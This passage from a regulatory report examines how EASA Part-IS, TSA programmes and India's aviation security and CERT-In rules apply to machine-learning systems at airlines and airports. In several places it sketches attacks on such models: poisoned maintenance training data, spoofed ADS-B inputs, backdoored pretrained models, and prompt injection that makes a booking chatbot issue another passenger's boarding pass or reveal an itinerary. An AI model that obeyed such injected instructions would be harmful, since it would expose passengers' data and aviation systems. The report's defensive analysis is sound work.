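| That airline's training or simulator branch, if it holds an EASA approval | Yes, for the part under the approval |
| Maintenance organisation approved under an agreement between the EU and its country | Depends on the agreement |
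| Software company that supplies a model to a European airline | Not for that reason alone, but the airline can impose duties by contract |

Part-IS can affect the rest of an airline even when it covers only one part. If an Indian airline's EASA-approved maintenance branch relies on a fault predictor that the airline runs, the branch must assess the risks from the airline's systems. The branch may then need the airline to protect the predictor differently, although Part-IS does not bind the airline as an operator.

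EASA supervises many of the approved organisations outside the EU and gives them 18 months to bring their systems into full operation. If that period runs from 22 February 2026, an Indian maintenance branch has until about August 2027, but it was still supposed to have the basic policies, roles and procedures in place on the first day.

EASA (2025) included the latest amendments in the December 2025 edition of its compiled rules. One of them, Regulation 2025/2293 of 10 November, mainly concerns organisations that declare their activities instead of applying for a certificate. These organisations no longer need advance approval for their information security manual or for changes to their security system. Another amendment sets information security requirements for ground handling companies. The edition also includes three EASA decisions that revise its guidance and suggested ways of complying,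 which do not have the force of the regulations.

### Part-IS applied to a supplier's model

Suppose a European airline uses a supplier's cloud model to predict engine faults, and relies on the predictions to inspect some engines less often. The clauses of Part-IS do not mention machine learning, so what follows is this report's application of them to the fault predictor.

#### The management system (IS.I.OR.200)

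The airline must set up an information security management system (ISMS), a documented way of finding and treating information security risks. The system must suit the nature and complexity of the airline's activities. An organisation can get an exemption if it shows that its activities pose no information security risk to aviation safety, but an airline could hardly show this.

The ISMS has to include the fault predictor even if the engineering department bought it without involving the IT department. A certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the general international standard for an ISMS, is not enough by itself, because a company can earn one by protecting only its customer and financial data. EASA expects the airline to add aviation safety to its risk assessment.

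#### Risk assessment (IS.I.OR.205)

The airline must list everything that could be exposed to information security risks, including the services and data it receives from others and its interfaces with other organisations. It must then identify the risks that could affect safety and assign each a level based on likelihood and severity. It must update this assessment when systems, interfaces or knowledge change, or when it learns new lessons from an incident.

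The list for the fault predictor would include the engine sensors, the old maintenance records used in training, the link to the supplier, the model and the advice it returns. Retraining the model would call for an update, and so might new research showing how to mislead such models.

Likelihood is the hardest part to estimate. Suppose the airline rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, multiplies them, and has to act on any score above 8. A hidden engine fault has a severity of 4. If the airline rates the likelihood of tampering at 2, the score is 8 and it can accept the risk, but at 3 the score is 12 and it has to act. Because there are no confirmed attacks on models in aviation, the airline could easily choose 2, and an inspector would find it hard to prove that this was wrong.

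Part-IS covers only risks to safety. An attack that made a booking assistant pay false refunds would normally fall outside it, however large the loss.

Companies that supply services such as surveillance data to air traffic control analyse how an attack would affect their own service, and the air traffic service provider evaluates what that would mean for safety. A surveillance company that used machine learning to detect false tracks would therefore have to tell the provider how the detector could fail.

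#### Risk treatment (IS.I.OR.210)

The airline must treat unacceptable risks by making an attack less likely to succeed, reducing its effect on safety, or avoiding the risk. It must check that the measures keep working and do not create new unacceptable risks. It must inform other organisations of any risk it shares with them. EASA does not accept insurance as a treatment, because a payment after an accident does not prevent it.

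The airline could ask the supplier of the fault predictor to compare the predictor's training data with the original workshop reports. It could reduce the effect of an attack by keeping some scheduled inspections regardless of the predictions, or avoid the risk by using the predictor only to add inspections. The last option gives up the savings from fewer inspections but protects against attacks the airline has not thought of.

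#### Detection, response and recovery (IS.I.OR.220)

The airline must detect "deviations from predetermined functional performance baselines" and trigger warnings when they occur. It must be able to contain an attack, control how the affected system fails, and return to a safe state within a recovery time it has set in advance.

The requirement for baselines suits machine learning, since an attack that misleads a model may leave no other sign. But the airline has to choose a baseline that an attack would disturb. Suppose the predictor normally flags 20 engines a month. That number would typically vary by four or five by chance, so an alarm for drops of more than three times this variation would sound only if the number fell below seven. An attack that hid a type of fault responsible for three of the 20 warnings would not set it off.

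For a second and possibly more sensitive check, the airline could send the predictor the same set of old records each week and compare its answers with the known results. This could reveal a change in the model if the set included the faults that the change affected. It would not reveal tampering with new sensor readings.

To recover, the airline could return to the standard inspection schedule until the supplier restored an earlier version of the model. This would work only if the supplier had kept that version and the airline had enough engineers for the extra inspections.

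#### Suppliers and reporting (IS.I.OR.215, 230 and 235)

Clause 235 makes an airline responsible for information security work that it contracts out. The airline must oversee the contractor, and the aviation authority must have access to the contractor on request. According to EASA, the clause covers only suppliers that carry out information security management for the airline, such as a company that monitors its network for intrusions.

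The supplier of the fault predictor would normally not be in this group. Clause 205 requires the airline to assess the risks from the supplier, and the airline can either add its own protections or require them in the contract. Clause 235 would not give the authority a right to inspect how the supplier trained the model, and the airline would have that right only if it had negotiated one. The result could be different if the airline also had the supplier monitor the predictor for attacks, because that might count as information security management.

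The rules on reporting are broader. Under clause 215, if a contractor could expose the airline to a safety-related information security risk, the airline must require the contractor to report security events to it. This would include the predictor's supplier. The contract should say what counts as an event, since a supplier might not think of strange training data as one. Under clause 230, the airline must report significant incidents and vulnerabilities to its authority and to whoever designed the affected system. In most cases, a full report is due within 72 hours.

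#### People, records and improvement (IS.I.OR.240 to 260)

The remaining clauses concern how the airline runs its ISMS.

| Subject | What the clause requires | Application to the fault predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel (240) | A senior manager with authority over funding, enough competent staff, and checks on the trustworthiness of people with access | At least one person, possibly an outside expert, should understand attacks on training data and inputs |
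| Records (245) | Risk and incident records for at least five years; contracts until five years after they end or change | The airline should also record which version of the model gave each prediction, or it may be unable to investigate later |
| Manual (250) | A manual describing the ISMS, available to the authority | The manual should name who can stop the airline from relying on the predictor |
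| Changes (255) | Approval of changes to the ISMS, or a procedure that the authority has approved | A retrained model is not in itself a change to the ISMS, so the supplier could update it without this approval |
| Improvement (260) | Regular assessment of how well the ISMS works, and another after an incident if necessary | The airline could have someone test whether it notices false maintenance records |

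The changes clause could leave a gap, because an authority might approve an airline's security system while the supplier retrains the predictor every month. The airline should still update its risk assessment when the predictor is retrained, but it can do so only if the supplier tells it about the retraining. The contract should therefore require the supplier to notify the airline of each new version.

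Part-IS also covers aircraft that makers have already certified against electronic attacks. EASA expects an airline to include such aircraft in its ISMS and to add organisational measures to the maker's security procedures. If a landing aid on board used a trained model, the airline would have to protect the aid's updates and stored runway data, even though it had not designed the aid. EASA also says that "information security" in Part-IS includes threats that are not digital. These might include a printed pattern on the ground, but EASA does not discuss that case.

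Some European operators also have duties under other EU laws. The aviation security regulation, 2015/1998, contains cybersecurity requirements for operators named in national security programmes. The EU treats these requirements as equivalent to Part-IS, except for the duty to report incidents under clause 230. Complying with NIS 2, the EU's general cybersecurity law, does not automatically count as complying with Part-IS, because the authority must check whether the operator's measures achieve the same effect.

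### TSA's requirements in the United States

TSA works through security programmes, which are documents that airlines and airports must follow as a condition of operating. In March 2023, it issued an emergency amendment to the programmes of certain US airlines and airports. Each of them had to write a plan for TSA's approval and test whether its measures worked. The plan had to cover four subjects:

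- Separate networks, so that operational systems can keep running safely if an attacker gets into the office network, and the other way round.
- Control over who can use critical systems.
- Continuous monitoring to detect and respond to threats.
- Timely security updates, starting with the most serious risks.

TSA had already required these operators to name a cybersecurity contact, report significant incidents to the government's cybersecurity agency, write a response plan and assess their vulnerabilities. The requirements are binding, but the programmes are confidential, so outsiders know the amendment mainly from TSA's announcement and cannot be certain of its exact terms in 2026. The permanent cybersecurity rule that TSA proposed in November 2024 would cover surface transport, mainly pipelines and railways, but not airlines or airports.

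The four subjects (access control, monitoring, network separation and security updates) fit conventional computer attacks better than attacks on AI models. Access control could protect an airline's own training data, and monitoring could include a model's outputs. Separate networks would not stop a false aircraft position from arriving through a normal data feed. A security update can repair a faulty software library, but a poisoned model may have to be retrained, and the developer must find the false data first.

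Foreign airlines that fly to the United States have security programmes under a separate set of TSA regulations. The 2023 announcement therefore does not settle what an Indian airline must do, and the airline has to check its own programme. The amendment covers only airlines and airports, so it also excludes the FAA's air traffic control.

### Whether rules need to mention AI

ICAO's standard and Part-IS set duties without naming the technology that operators use. Part-IS's definition of a vulnerability includes weaknesses in a system's design, procedures or implementation. A model that gives a wrong answer after a tiny change to its input has such a weakness. The "data and information" that an airline must assess also includes training data, so a regulator could already object if an airline's assessment left out poisoning of that data.

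Neutral rules also continue to apply as new attacks appear. If the Commission had listed AI attacks in Part-IS when it adopted Regulation 2023/203 in October 2022, it would probably have left out prompt injection, which was named only the month before. Part-IS covered the new attack without an amendment because it requires airlines to reassess risks when knowledge changes. Neutral rules also avoid arguments about whether a product counts as AI. An airline may not know that a supplier's scheduling tool contains a trained model, but it has to assess the tool either way.

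The argument for naming AI in the rules is that an airline could pass an ordinary security audit even if its training data had been poisoned. Security staff usually look for intruders, malicious software and unauthorised changes, and poisoning may involve none of these. A maintenance worker with a valid login could relabel a few damaged bearings as sound, and the security system would record an authorised user doing routine work. False ADS-B tracks could also enter a training set through a receiver that was working normally.

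Model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy when conditions change, is even easier to overlook. A fault predictor trained on older engines may become less accurate as the airline buys new ones. Because drift involves no attacker, security staff may see it as an engineering problem, while engineers may assume that whoever is responsible for the model's security is also watching its accuracy. Drift matters for security because it can hide an attack. If the predictor's accuracy has been falling for months, a further drop caused by false data will not look unusual.

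Some standards bodies and companies already treat the security of AI as a separate subject. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard linked to the EU AI Act, covers attacks on confidentiality and inputs designed to cause errors, and sets criteria for judging whether a protection is good enough. It reached the public enquiry stage in May 2026 and is listed for publication in January 2027. In the United States, a committee of manufacturers wrote the Aerospace Industries Association's paper *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation*.

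The existing duties seem broad enough. The larger problem is that operators and inspectors may not know how to apply them to a trained model. Guidance could fix much of this. EASA already publishes example threat scenarios alongside Part-IS, and it could add poisoned training data or false sensor inputs without a change to the law. Guidance would help less with suppliers, because it cannot give an airline or its authority the right to examine a model. That right would have to come from a contract or a new binding rule, and the EU's draft specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, may eventually lead to such a rule.

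## What do India's aviation rules require of operators?

Indian aviation rules require airlines, airports and other aviation businesses to identify and protect their critical computer systems, watch for intruders and prepare a response plan. BCAS, the security regulator, enforces these duties. The fines for neglecting them are small, but an airline or airport that fails to carry out its approved security programme commits a criminal offence. None of the duties mentions machine learning, so operators have to work out which of their trained models the rules cover.

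### The duties in rules 49 and 50

The main text is the Government of India's *Aircraft (Security) Rules, 2023*, which replaced rules from 2011. The rules bind every "entity", a term that includes airport operators, aircraft operators, ground handlers, maintenance companies, fuel suppliers, caterers and anyone else who provides a service at an airport or another civil aviation facility. The definition does not name air traffic services, but the Airports Authority of India provides these at airports, so it is almost certainly an entity.

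Under rule 49, each entity must:

- identify the critical information and communication technology systems and data that it uses for civil aviation, and protect them from "unauthorised access, modification and use", in line with a risk assessment and the national security programme;
- make properly selected and trained staff responsible for this work;
- decide what qualifications those staff need, in consultation with the central government.

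Rule 50 requires procedures to detect unauthorised access to these systems and data, and a cybersecurity response plan that meets BCAS's specifications. Rule 51 adds a duty to report security incidents.

The official text is notification G.S.R. 596(E) in the Gazette of India, dated 9 August 2023. The legal database Legitquest carries a full copy, but the gazette prevails if the two differ. The Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Aircraft (Security) Amendment Rules, 2024* (2024), also in the gazette, confirm the notification's number and date. They add two rules and leave rules 49 and 50 unchanged.

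Rule 49 closely follows ICAO's Standard 4.9.1 but also requires trained staff. It omits supply chain security, which ICAO only recommends. It also describes the threat more narrowly, as a computer intrusion, while ICAO's standard refers to "unlawful interference". Someone who lays a printed pattern beside a runway or broadcasts a false ADS-B position gains no access to the operator's systems and modifies nothing in them. BCAS could argue that the attacker is making unauthorised "use" of the model, but that would be a strained reading of the word.

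Other rules may fill part of the gap. Rule 2 defines unlawful interference to include communicating false information that endangers an aircraft in flight. A spoofed position could qualify, and an operator's security programme must guard against all unlawful interference. Rule 30A, one of the two added in 2024, forbids anyone to communicate false information that endangers an aircraft or disrupts operations. The government probably had hoax bomb threats in mind, but the rule could also apply to spoofing. However, it binds the attacker and does not require an operator to detect the false signal.

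Rule 50 is narrower still because it covers only the detection of unauthorised access. If a maintenance worker with a valid login falsifies training records, the change is arguably an unauthorised modification that the airline should have prevented under rule 49. But the worker had permission to open the records, so rule 50 may not require the airline to have any means of detecting the change. Part-IS goes further by requiring the detection of unusual performance.

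### Security programmes, inspections and directions

Rule 10 requires each airport operator and aircraft operator to write a security programme that fits the national one, get it approved by the Director General (in these rules, the head of BCAS, not of DGCA) and carry it out. Any amendment also needs approval. If a programme named a particular version of a trained model, the airline would need BCAS's approval again whenever the supplier retrained it. Describing how the airline tests each new version would be more practical.

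Under rule 58, BCAS inspectors may, at reasonable times, enter any place or aircraft they need to see, and they may ask for records and data. The operator must also run its own written quality control programme. An inspector could use these powers to ask an airline how it protects its training data. As under Part-IS, however, the inspector may learn little about a supplier's model unless the airline's contract gives the airline access to the supplier's records.

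BCAS can add detail in several ways, which differ in legal force:

- Rule 3(2)(k) lets it frame guidelines on protecting critical aviation systems against cyber threats. The rules set no penalty for ignoring a guideline as such.
- Rule 62 lets it issue written directions in the interests of national security. These are binding on whoever receives them.
- Section 6 of India's 2024 aviation law, which The Gazette of India published as *The Bharatiya Vayuyan Adhiniyam, 2024* (2024), lets it issue directions by order when the security of India or of civil aviation requires them. These are also binding, and wilfully disobeying one is a crime.

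A guideline can become binding if BCAS repeats it in a direction or if an operator writes it into its approved programme. For example, BCAS could use these routes to require airports to test their baggage detectors against objects designed to mislead them, without waiting for the government to change rule 49.

Baggage detectors also come under rule 61, which forbids installing security equipment below the minimum specification that BCAS or the government has set. Such a specification may be the simplest way to regulate machine learning in screening, because it can include a test that the equipment must pass.

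### When a trained model is "critical"

The rules do not define a critical system, but an operator could reasonably adapt their definition of a "vulnerable aerodrome area or point" to its computers. That term covers a facility whose damage or destruction would seriously impair the working of an aerodrome. Under the adapted test, a system would be critical if its loss or corruption could endanger people or seriously disrupt flights. Whether an AI model is critical would therefore depend more on how the operator uses it than on how it works.

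A chatbot that only tells passengers their gate and boarding time is probably not critical, because screens and staff give the same information. This changes if it can also issue boarding passes or move passengers between flights, because it then needs access to the departure control system, which holds each flight's passenger list and is clearly critical. Someone who used prompt injection to obtain another passenger's boarding pass would be using that system without authorisation. The airline would therefore have to limit what the chatbot can do in that system, even if it did not list the chatbot itself as critical.

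An airline that uses an engine-health model only to add inspections could reasonably class it as useful but not critical. An airline that relies on the model to inspect some engines less often should class it as critical. The maintenance records the model uses are probably critical data in both cases, since engineers also rely on them for other work.

Rule 49 does not make clear whether an airline's duty covers a model in a supplier's cloud. The rule refers to each entity's own critical systems ("its" systems), so the airline might argue that the model belongs to the supplier. BCAS would probably reject this reading because it would let an airline escape the duty by outsourcing. The supplier itself may not count as an entity if it provides nothing at an Indian airport.

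An **arrival sequencer**, a tool that sets the landing order at a busy airport, is the clearest of the three cases. Controllers can work without it, but more slowly, and a wrong order affects many aircraft at once. The loss of a system that only passed on flight plans caused the delays at Delhi in November 2025.

Classing the sequencer as critical would require the Airports Authority to stop intruders from changing its software or stored data, but this would not keep out false ADS-B positions, which would arrive through the normal feed. Rule 10 applies to airport and aircraft operators, but at Delhi a private company operates the airport while the Airports Authority provides air traffic control. The criminal offence of failing to carry out a security programme may therefore not apply to the people who run the sequencer there.

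### Penalties and incentives

In September 2024, Zulfiquar Hasan, then head of BCAS, called cyberattacks on aviation "real, evolving, and potentially catastrophic", according to ThePrint. Yet the Government of India sorts most breaches into six penalty levels and puts breaches of rules 49 and 50 in the lowest, along with failing to display an airport entry permit. The table gives the maximum penalty for an organisation with more than 300 employees. A lakh is 100,000 and a crore is 10 million.

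| Breach | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Failing to identify and protect critical systems (rule 49) | ₹5 lakh (Level 1) |
| Failing to detect intrusions or have a response plan (rule 50) | ₹5 lakh (Level 1) |
| Building an inadequate perimeter wall (rule 17) | ₹10 lakh (Level 2) |
| Installing security equipment below specification (rule 61) | ₹10 lakh (Level 2) |
| Changing a security programme without approval (rule 10) | ₹30 lakh (Level 3) |
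| Disobeying a direction under rule 62 | ₹1 crore (up to Level 6) |
| Failing to carry out an approved security programme (rule 10) | Two years' imprisonment, a fine of ₹1 crore, or both |

For an organisation with up to 150 employees, the Level 1 maximum is only ₹50,000.

Suppose a large airline could meet rule 49 for its engine-health model by spending ₹50 lakh a year on testing and monitoring. If it spends nothing, the maximum penalty for failing to protect the model is ₹5 lakh, so it would save money even if BCAS inspected it every year and always found the breach. The schedule lists the duty to protect systems, the duties concerning staff and the duties in rule 50 as separate items, so an official might impose three penalties, but the total of ₹15 lakh would still be far below the cost of complying.

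Operators have other reasons to protect the systems that keep flights running. *Aviation Cyber Security in India* (2025), a law journal article, describes how a ransomware attack on SpiceJet in May 2022 delayed flights for hours and stranded hundreds of passengers.

An airline has less to lose when the harm falls on its passengers. *Aviation Cyber Security in India* also reports that in 2021 Air India disclosed a breach affecting about 4.5 million travellers. The 2023 rules did not yet exist, but a ₹5 lakh penalty would have come to about 11 paise per traveller.

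The offence under rule 10 is a much stronger deterrent, but it gives operators a reason to promise as little as possible about their models. An airline that skips a monthly comparison of training data with workshop reports could be committing a crime if its approved programme includes that check, but commits at most a Level 1 breach if the programme doesn't cover training data. BCAS can counter this by refusing to approve vague programmes, provided its staff know what to ask for.

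Prosecution is also uncertain. A court can act only on a complaint that the head of BCAS has made or approved, within a year of learning of the offence. The accused can usually end the case by paying a set sum (₹1 crore for a large organisation under rule 10), but not for a similar offence within five years. The 2024 law has no section on which managers answer for a company's offence, so it is unclear who would go to prison.

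Breaching a direction under rule 62 carries a large penalty without a criminal trial. But if another rule already sets a penalty for the same breach, that penalty applies instead. A direction that merely repeated rule 49 would therefore leave the maximum at ₹5 lakh. To make the higher penalty available, BCAS would have to require something new and specific, such as a test of each retrained model.

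BCAS can also suspend an entity's security clearance or programme for up to a year, cancel it or attach conditions, normally after a hearing. According to the government's Press Information Bureau, BCAS revoked the clearance of the ground handling company Celebi and its associated companies on 15 May 2025, on grounds of national security. The case did not involve cybersecurity. Suspending a large airline's programme would strand its passengers, so BCAS is unlikely to do it over a badly protected AI model and more likely to attach conditions.

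### Whether the 2023 rules are still in force

The government made the 2023 security rules under the Aircraft Act, 1934, which the Bharatiya Vayuyan Adhiniyam, 2024 replaced on 1 January 2025. Section 43 of the new law preserves rules made under the old one as far as they are consistent with it, so the change of law did not end the 2023 rules. Their penalties are also consistent with the new law, which allows the same maximum of two years' imprisonment and a ₹1 crore fine for breaking a rule.

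The Bharatiya Vayuyan Niyam, 2026, published in the gazette on 31 October, does not appear to affect them either. In January it replaces the Aircraft Rules, 1937, a separate set that deals mainly with safety. Business Standard's *New aircraft rules to replace 1937 framework, take effect from January 1* (2026) reports that the new rules keep many of the existing requirements. IANS counts 220 rules, on subjects that include airworthiness, air navigation services and safety management. Neither report lists aviation security or cybersecurity among the subjects.

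The safety management rules could still matter for machine learning if they require operators to look for all kinds of hazards. An airline would then have to consider the risk of a model giving wrong answers, whether or not anyone had attacked it, and DGCA would supervise the same model that BCAS inspects for security.

The Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says that a draft to replace the 2023 security rules, the Vayuyan Suraksha Niyam, 2025 ("aviation security rules"), is at an advanced stage of approval. It is not clear whether the government has notified the final version since, so operators should check the gazette before relying on the rule numbers and penalties above. They should not use DGCA's website for this, because its index still lists the 2011 rules that the 2023 rules replaced.

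### What BCAS has issued

The national civil aviation security programme, last updated in 2024, sets out what operators must include in their own security programmes. The Ministry of Civil Aviation (2024) told Parliament in July 2024 that the national programme places cybersecurity duties on airports, airlines and air traffic services. Its detailed requirements do not appear to be public. Rule 54 requires operators to keep their own programmes confidential, so outsiders cannot compare how airlines treat their trained models.

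BCAS issued Aviation Cyber Security Guidelines in 2025. The Ministry of Civil Aviation calls them comprehensive in its annual report but does not describe their contents. BCAS does not appear to have published them, so it is unknown whether they cover poisoned training data or prompt injection. An operator that has received them should check whether they came with a binding direction.

BCAS's other instructions are spread across many orders and circulars. A committee is combining them into one document with eight subject areas, including screening, technical specifications and training. Cybersecurity is not one of the eight, though it could fall under "miscellaneous policies".

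The bureau's most specific work on AI concerns its use as a security tool. It has drawn up specifications for airport cameras with AI, which were awaiting the ministry's approval. It is also developing a face recognition system for staff access, which would replace the access system in use at 48 airports. If the camera specifications take effect, rule 61 will make them binding on airports. The ministry's report does not mention whether they include tests against deliberate attacks, such as a mask or a printed pattern.

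A lack of expertise may limit what BCAS can do with its powers. Reviewing how an airline protects a trained model takes specialist knowledge, and BCAS may have few people with it. BCAS approved 519 security programmes of all kinds in 2025, about two for each working day. It has 598 approved posts and fills many of them with staff on loan from other organisations. In 2025, 34 of its officers attended a cybersecurity workshop run with Britain's Department for Transport. In March 2024, the Ministry of Civil Aviation advertised for a cybersecurity consultant to work at BCAS, initially for one year.

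### The claimed "DGCA guidelines"

Some vendors describe detailed DGCA cybersecurity rules. 63SATS's *Decoding the DGCA Guidelines* (2025), an article by a cybersecurity company, claims that DGCA "mandates" a formal system for managing cyber risk, along with incident reporting, staff training and checks on suppliers. But the article gives no title, number or date for such a document, and no matching published DGCA requirement has come to light. Its wording is also tentative, describing the requirements as "continually being refined" and referring to what operators are "typically" required to do.

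DGCA's website index has no entry for cybersecurity. This is only weak evidence that DGCA has no cybersecurity requirement, because one could appear in a longer document on another subject. 63SATS may have confused DGCA with BCAS. It traces the supposed DGCA guidelines to ICAO's Annex 17, which India implements through BCAS, and BCAS issued its own guidelines in the same year.

DGCA could issue such requirements under Section 4 of the 2024 law, which lets it give binding directions on subjects that include aircraft maintenance, air traffic management systems and protection against unlawful interference. It could, for instance, direct airlines not to reduce engine inspections based on a model's output until they had tested the model against false data. Until DGCA publishes such requirements, if a vendor urges an operator to comply with "DGCA guidelines", the operator should ask for the document's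 number and date.

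## What do India's general cybersecurity and AI rules add?

India's general laws require airlines and airports to keep computer logs, report cyber incidents and, from May 2027, meet new standards for protecting passengers' personal data. None of these laws is mainly about AI. Narayanan, Gupta and Sakarya (2026) confirm in the legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* that India does not yet have a comprehensive AI law. Most of the detail on AI comes from CERT-In, the national cyber incident agency. Much of what CERT-In publishes is guidance, although news reports often call it mandatory.

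The table puts the main texts in order of legal force.

| Text | Legal force | What it adds for an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Information Technology Act, 2000, section 70 | Binding, but only for systems the government has declared "protected" | Strict security rules and a serious criminal offence for intruders |
| Section 70B of the same Act, and CERT-In's directions of April 2022 | Binding on companies and government bodies | Logs, synchronised clocks and incident reports |
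| Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023, and its 2025 Rules | Binding, with the main duties starting in May 2027 | Security for passengers' data |
| CERT-In's audit policy guidelines, July 2025 | Binding on approved auditors; doubtful for most operators | A yearly audit |
| CERT-In's AI security audit guidelines, November 2026 | Unclear | Risk tiers and audits for AI systems |
| CERT-In's texts on component inventories, AI-assisted attacks and manufacturers | Guidance | Lists of components, patch times and disclosure by suppliers |
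| India AI Governance Guidelines, November 2025 | Policy, with no direct duties | Principles for regulators and companies |

### Protected systems

Section 70 lets the government declare a computer system protected if it affects critical information infrastructure. The Act defines such infrastructure as computers whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, public health or safety. Anyone who enters a protected system without authorisation, or tries to, faces up to ten years in prison.

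Rules from 2018 require an organisation that runs a protected system to have a security steering committee, a chief information security officer and an information security management system (ISMS). The organisation must also analyse threats and weaknesses at least once a year and after any significant change. If the government declared an airport's arrival sequencer a protected system, retraining its model could count as a significant change, and the Airports Authority of India would then have to repeat the analysis after each retraining.

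The best-known protected systems are the Aadhaar identity database and the systems of some banks and payment companies. No aviation system is widely known to have this status. This is weak evidence that none has it, because the government declares protected systems one at a time in the gazette and does not appear to publish a full list. An operator should be able to find out from the National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre, the agency in charge of this work, whether any of its own systems are protected systems.

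Even then, the offence would have much the same gap as rule 49 of the aviation security rules, because false ADS-B positions mislead the sequencer from outside the system.

### CERT-In's directions and its guidelines

Subsection (4) of Section 70B lets CERT-In issue security guidelines and advisories. Subsection (6) lets it demand information from companies, data centres and others, and give them directions. Only these demands and directions carry a penalty. Under subsection (7), anyone who ignores one can be imprisoned for up to a year, fined up to ₹1 crore (₹1 lakh until 2023), or both. A court can take up a case only on a complaint from an officer whom CERT-In has authorised.

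CERT-In used its power to give directions on 28 April 2022. Three of the duties matter most to operators:

- They must keep logs of all their computer systems for a rolling 180 days. CERT-In later explained that they may store these abroad if they can produce them on request.
- They must synchronise their clocks with official time servers or with sources that agree with them.
- They must report listed types of incident within six hours. The list includes attacks on AI and machine-learning systems.

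The clock rule can decide whether an investigation succeeds. Suppose a maintenance supplier's log shows that someone changed a training record at 10:05, and the airline's log shows that a contractor signed in at 10:10. The contractor appears to be innocent. But if the supplier's clock was ten minutes slow, the change happened at 10:15, five minutes after the contractor signed in.

The log rule was written for conventional systems and does not specify what an operator should record about a trained model. A sign-in log could help investigators trace an intruder, but it would be much less useful after a prompt injection unless the airline had also kept the messages its AI assistant read.

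### Passengers' personal data

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act covers digital data about any identifiable person. That includes a chatbot's conversations with customers, a passport scan and a face template, but not an engine's temperature readings. The government notified the Rules in November 2025 and set three start dates:

- The provisions that create the Data Protection Board, which can impose penalties, started in November 2025.
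- The provisions on consent managers, companies that help people control who uses their data, started in November 2026.
- The duties on organisations that use personal data start in May 2027.

The government said in 2025 that it wanted to shorten this timetable, so operators should check the gazette for an earlier date. In the meantime, section 43A of the Information Technology Act still applies. It requires a company to pay compensation if its negligence in protecting sensitive data, such as biometric or payment details, causes someone a loss.

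From May 2027, an airline will have to take reasonable security measures, including encryption, access control and monitoring. It will remain responsible for data that a supplier handles on its behalf, and will have to require the supplier by contract to protect that data. A breach includes unauthorised disclosure, so if a hidden instruction made a booking assistant reveal another passenger's itinerary, that would be a breach even if nobody had broken into a computer.

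The maximum penalty for inadequate security is ₹250 crore, which is 5,000 times the ₹5 lakh maximum for leaving an engine-health model unprotected. For a breach the size of Air India's in 2021, the ₹250 crore penalty would be about ₹556 per traveller, compared with 11 paise under the aviation security rules. An airline that based its security spending on these penalties would spend far more on securing its chatbot than on securing the model that helps decide when to inspect engines.

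The government can also designate organisations that handle large amounts of data or sensitive data as "significant". These organisations will have to carry out a yearly impact assessment and audit, and check that their algorithms are unlikely to harm people's rights. These duties are the closest the Act comes to regulating AI, but they are aimed at privacy and fairness more than at attacks.

Read literally, the Rules appear to require organisations to keep personal data and the related logs for at least a year, so that the authorities can ask for them. This would conflict with the promise of Digi Yatra, the face recognition scheme, that airports delete passengers' data within 24 hours of departure. Keeping face images for a year would also give an attacker much more to steal.

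### Yearly audits

Under its *Comprehensive Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines* (July 2025), CERT-In expects organisations to audit all their information and communication systems at least once a year. The auditors come from CERT-In's list of approved firms, which had 231 members in 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau. A firm has a conflict of interest if it audits a security measure it helped to install. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the guidelines also cover audits of AI systems and of AI component inventories.

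Auditors must rate each weakness on two scales. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates its severity from 0 to 10, and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that attackers will use it. The second system covers only flaws listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. If someone could mislead a fault predictor by relabelling 12 bearings, that weakness would not be listed and would have no exploit prediction score, so an auditor who ranked the findings by these scores could easily put it last.

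It is uncertain whether an airline has to follow these guidelines. CERT-In calls them binding on approved auditors and on "auditee entities covered under the relevant provisions", but does not list those entities. Elsewhere in the document, it describes the guidelines as a reference. The law firm AZB & Partners (2025) connects them to CERT-In's power to give directions. This reading is reasonable because the preamble cites that power, but a court might expect a direction that carries criminal penalties to state more clearly whom it binds.

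The position is simpler for auditors, who accept CERT-In's conditions when they join its list. It is also simpler for financial companies because, according to the summary on Mondaq, the Reserve Bank of India and the securities regulator require them to use approved auditors. BCAS could require the same of airlines and airports, and may already have done so in the unpublished parts of the national security programme.

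### Inventories of AI components

A bill of materials is an inventory of a product's components. CERT-In's *Advisories* page links to version 2.0 of its technical guidelines on bills of materials for software, hardware, cryptography, quantum components and AI. An AI bill of materials would typically record a model's name and version, the pretrained model it came from, the datasets used to train it, the software libraries it needs and a digital fingerprint of the finished file.

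Such a list is most useful when someone finds a flaw in a shared component. Suppose an airline uses 60 AI tools from 25 suppliers, and researchers discover a backdoor in a popular pretrained model. If the airline has a list for each tool, it can search for the model's name and find the affected tools in minutes, rather than writing to all 25 suppliers and waiting for their answers.

The inventory does not show whether the components are safe. It can list the dataset used to train a fault predictor without showing that the dataset contains false records. It also goes out of date whenever the supplier retrains the model, and some suppliers will not want to disclose their data sources.

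CERT-In wrote the guidelines mainly for government, the public sector, essential services and the software industry. The guidelines create no offence, so an airline that wants an inventory from a foreign supplier will normally have to require it in the contract. This is best done before signing, because the supplier has little reason to agree later.

### Patch times

CERT-In's blueprint of 25 May 2026 is mainly about attackers who use AI to find and exploit flaws quickly. It also lists attacks on AI itself, including prompt injection, poisoned training data and model theft. It recommends giving users and programs only the access they need and requiring human approval for critical automated actions. According to the law firm JSA (2026), it also recommends policies on which AI tools staff may use. Without such a policy, an engineer might paste confidential maintenance data into a public chatbot.

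The most specific part sets time limits for fixing flaws. The table combines accounts from a legal commentary on Mondaq and from Digital Terminal's *CERT-In Mandates 12-Hour Fix Window as AI-Powered Cyber Threats Escalate*.

| Type of flaw | Recommended limit |
|---|---|
| Attackers are known to use it, and it affects a system that faces the internet | 12 hours |
| Critical, and exposed to the outside | 1 day |
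| Attackers are using it on internal systems | 1 day, with a record of the mitigation |
| It affects a high-value internal system | 3 days |
| High severity | 5 days, depending on operations |

CERT-In wants such short limits because the longer a server stays exposed, the more likely attackers are to find it. If they have a 2% chance of finding it in any hour, they have about a 22% chance of finding it within 12 hours and about a 91% chance within five days.

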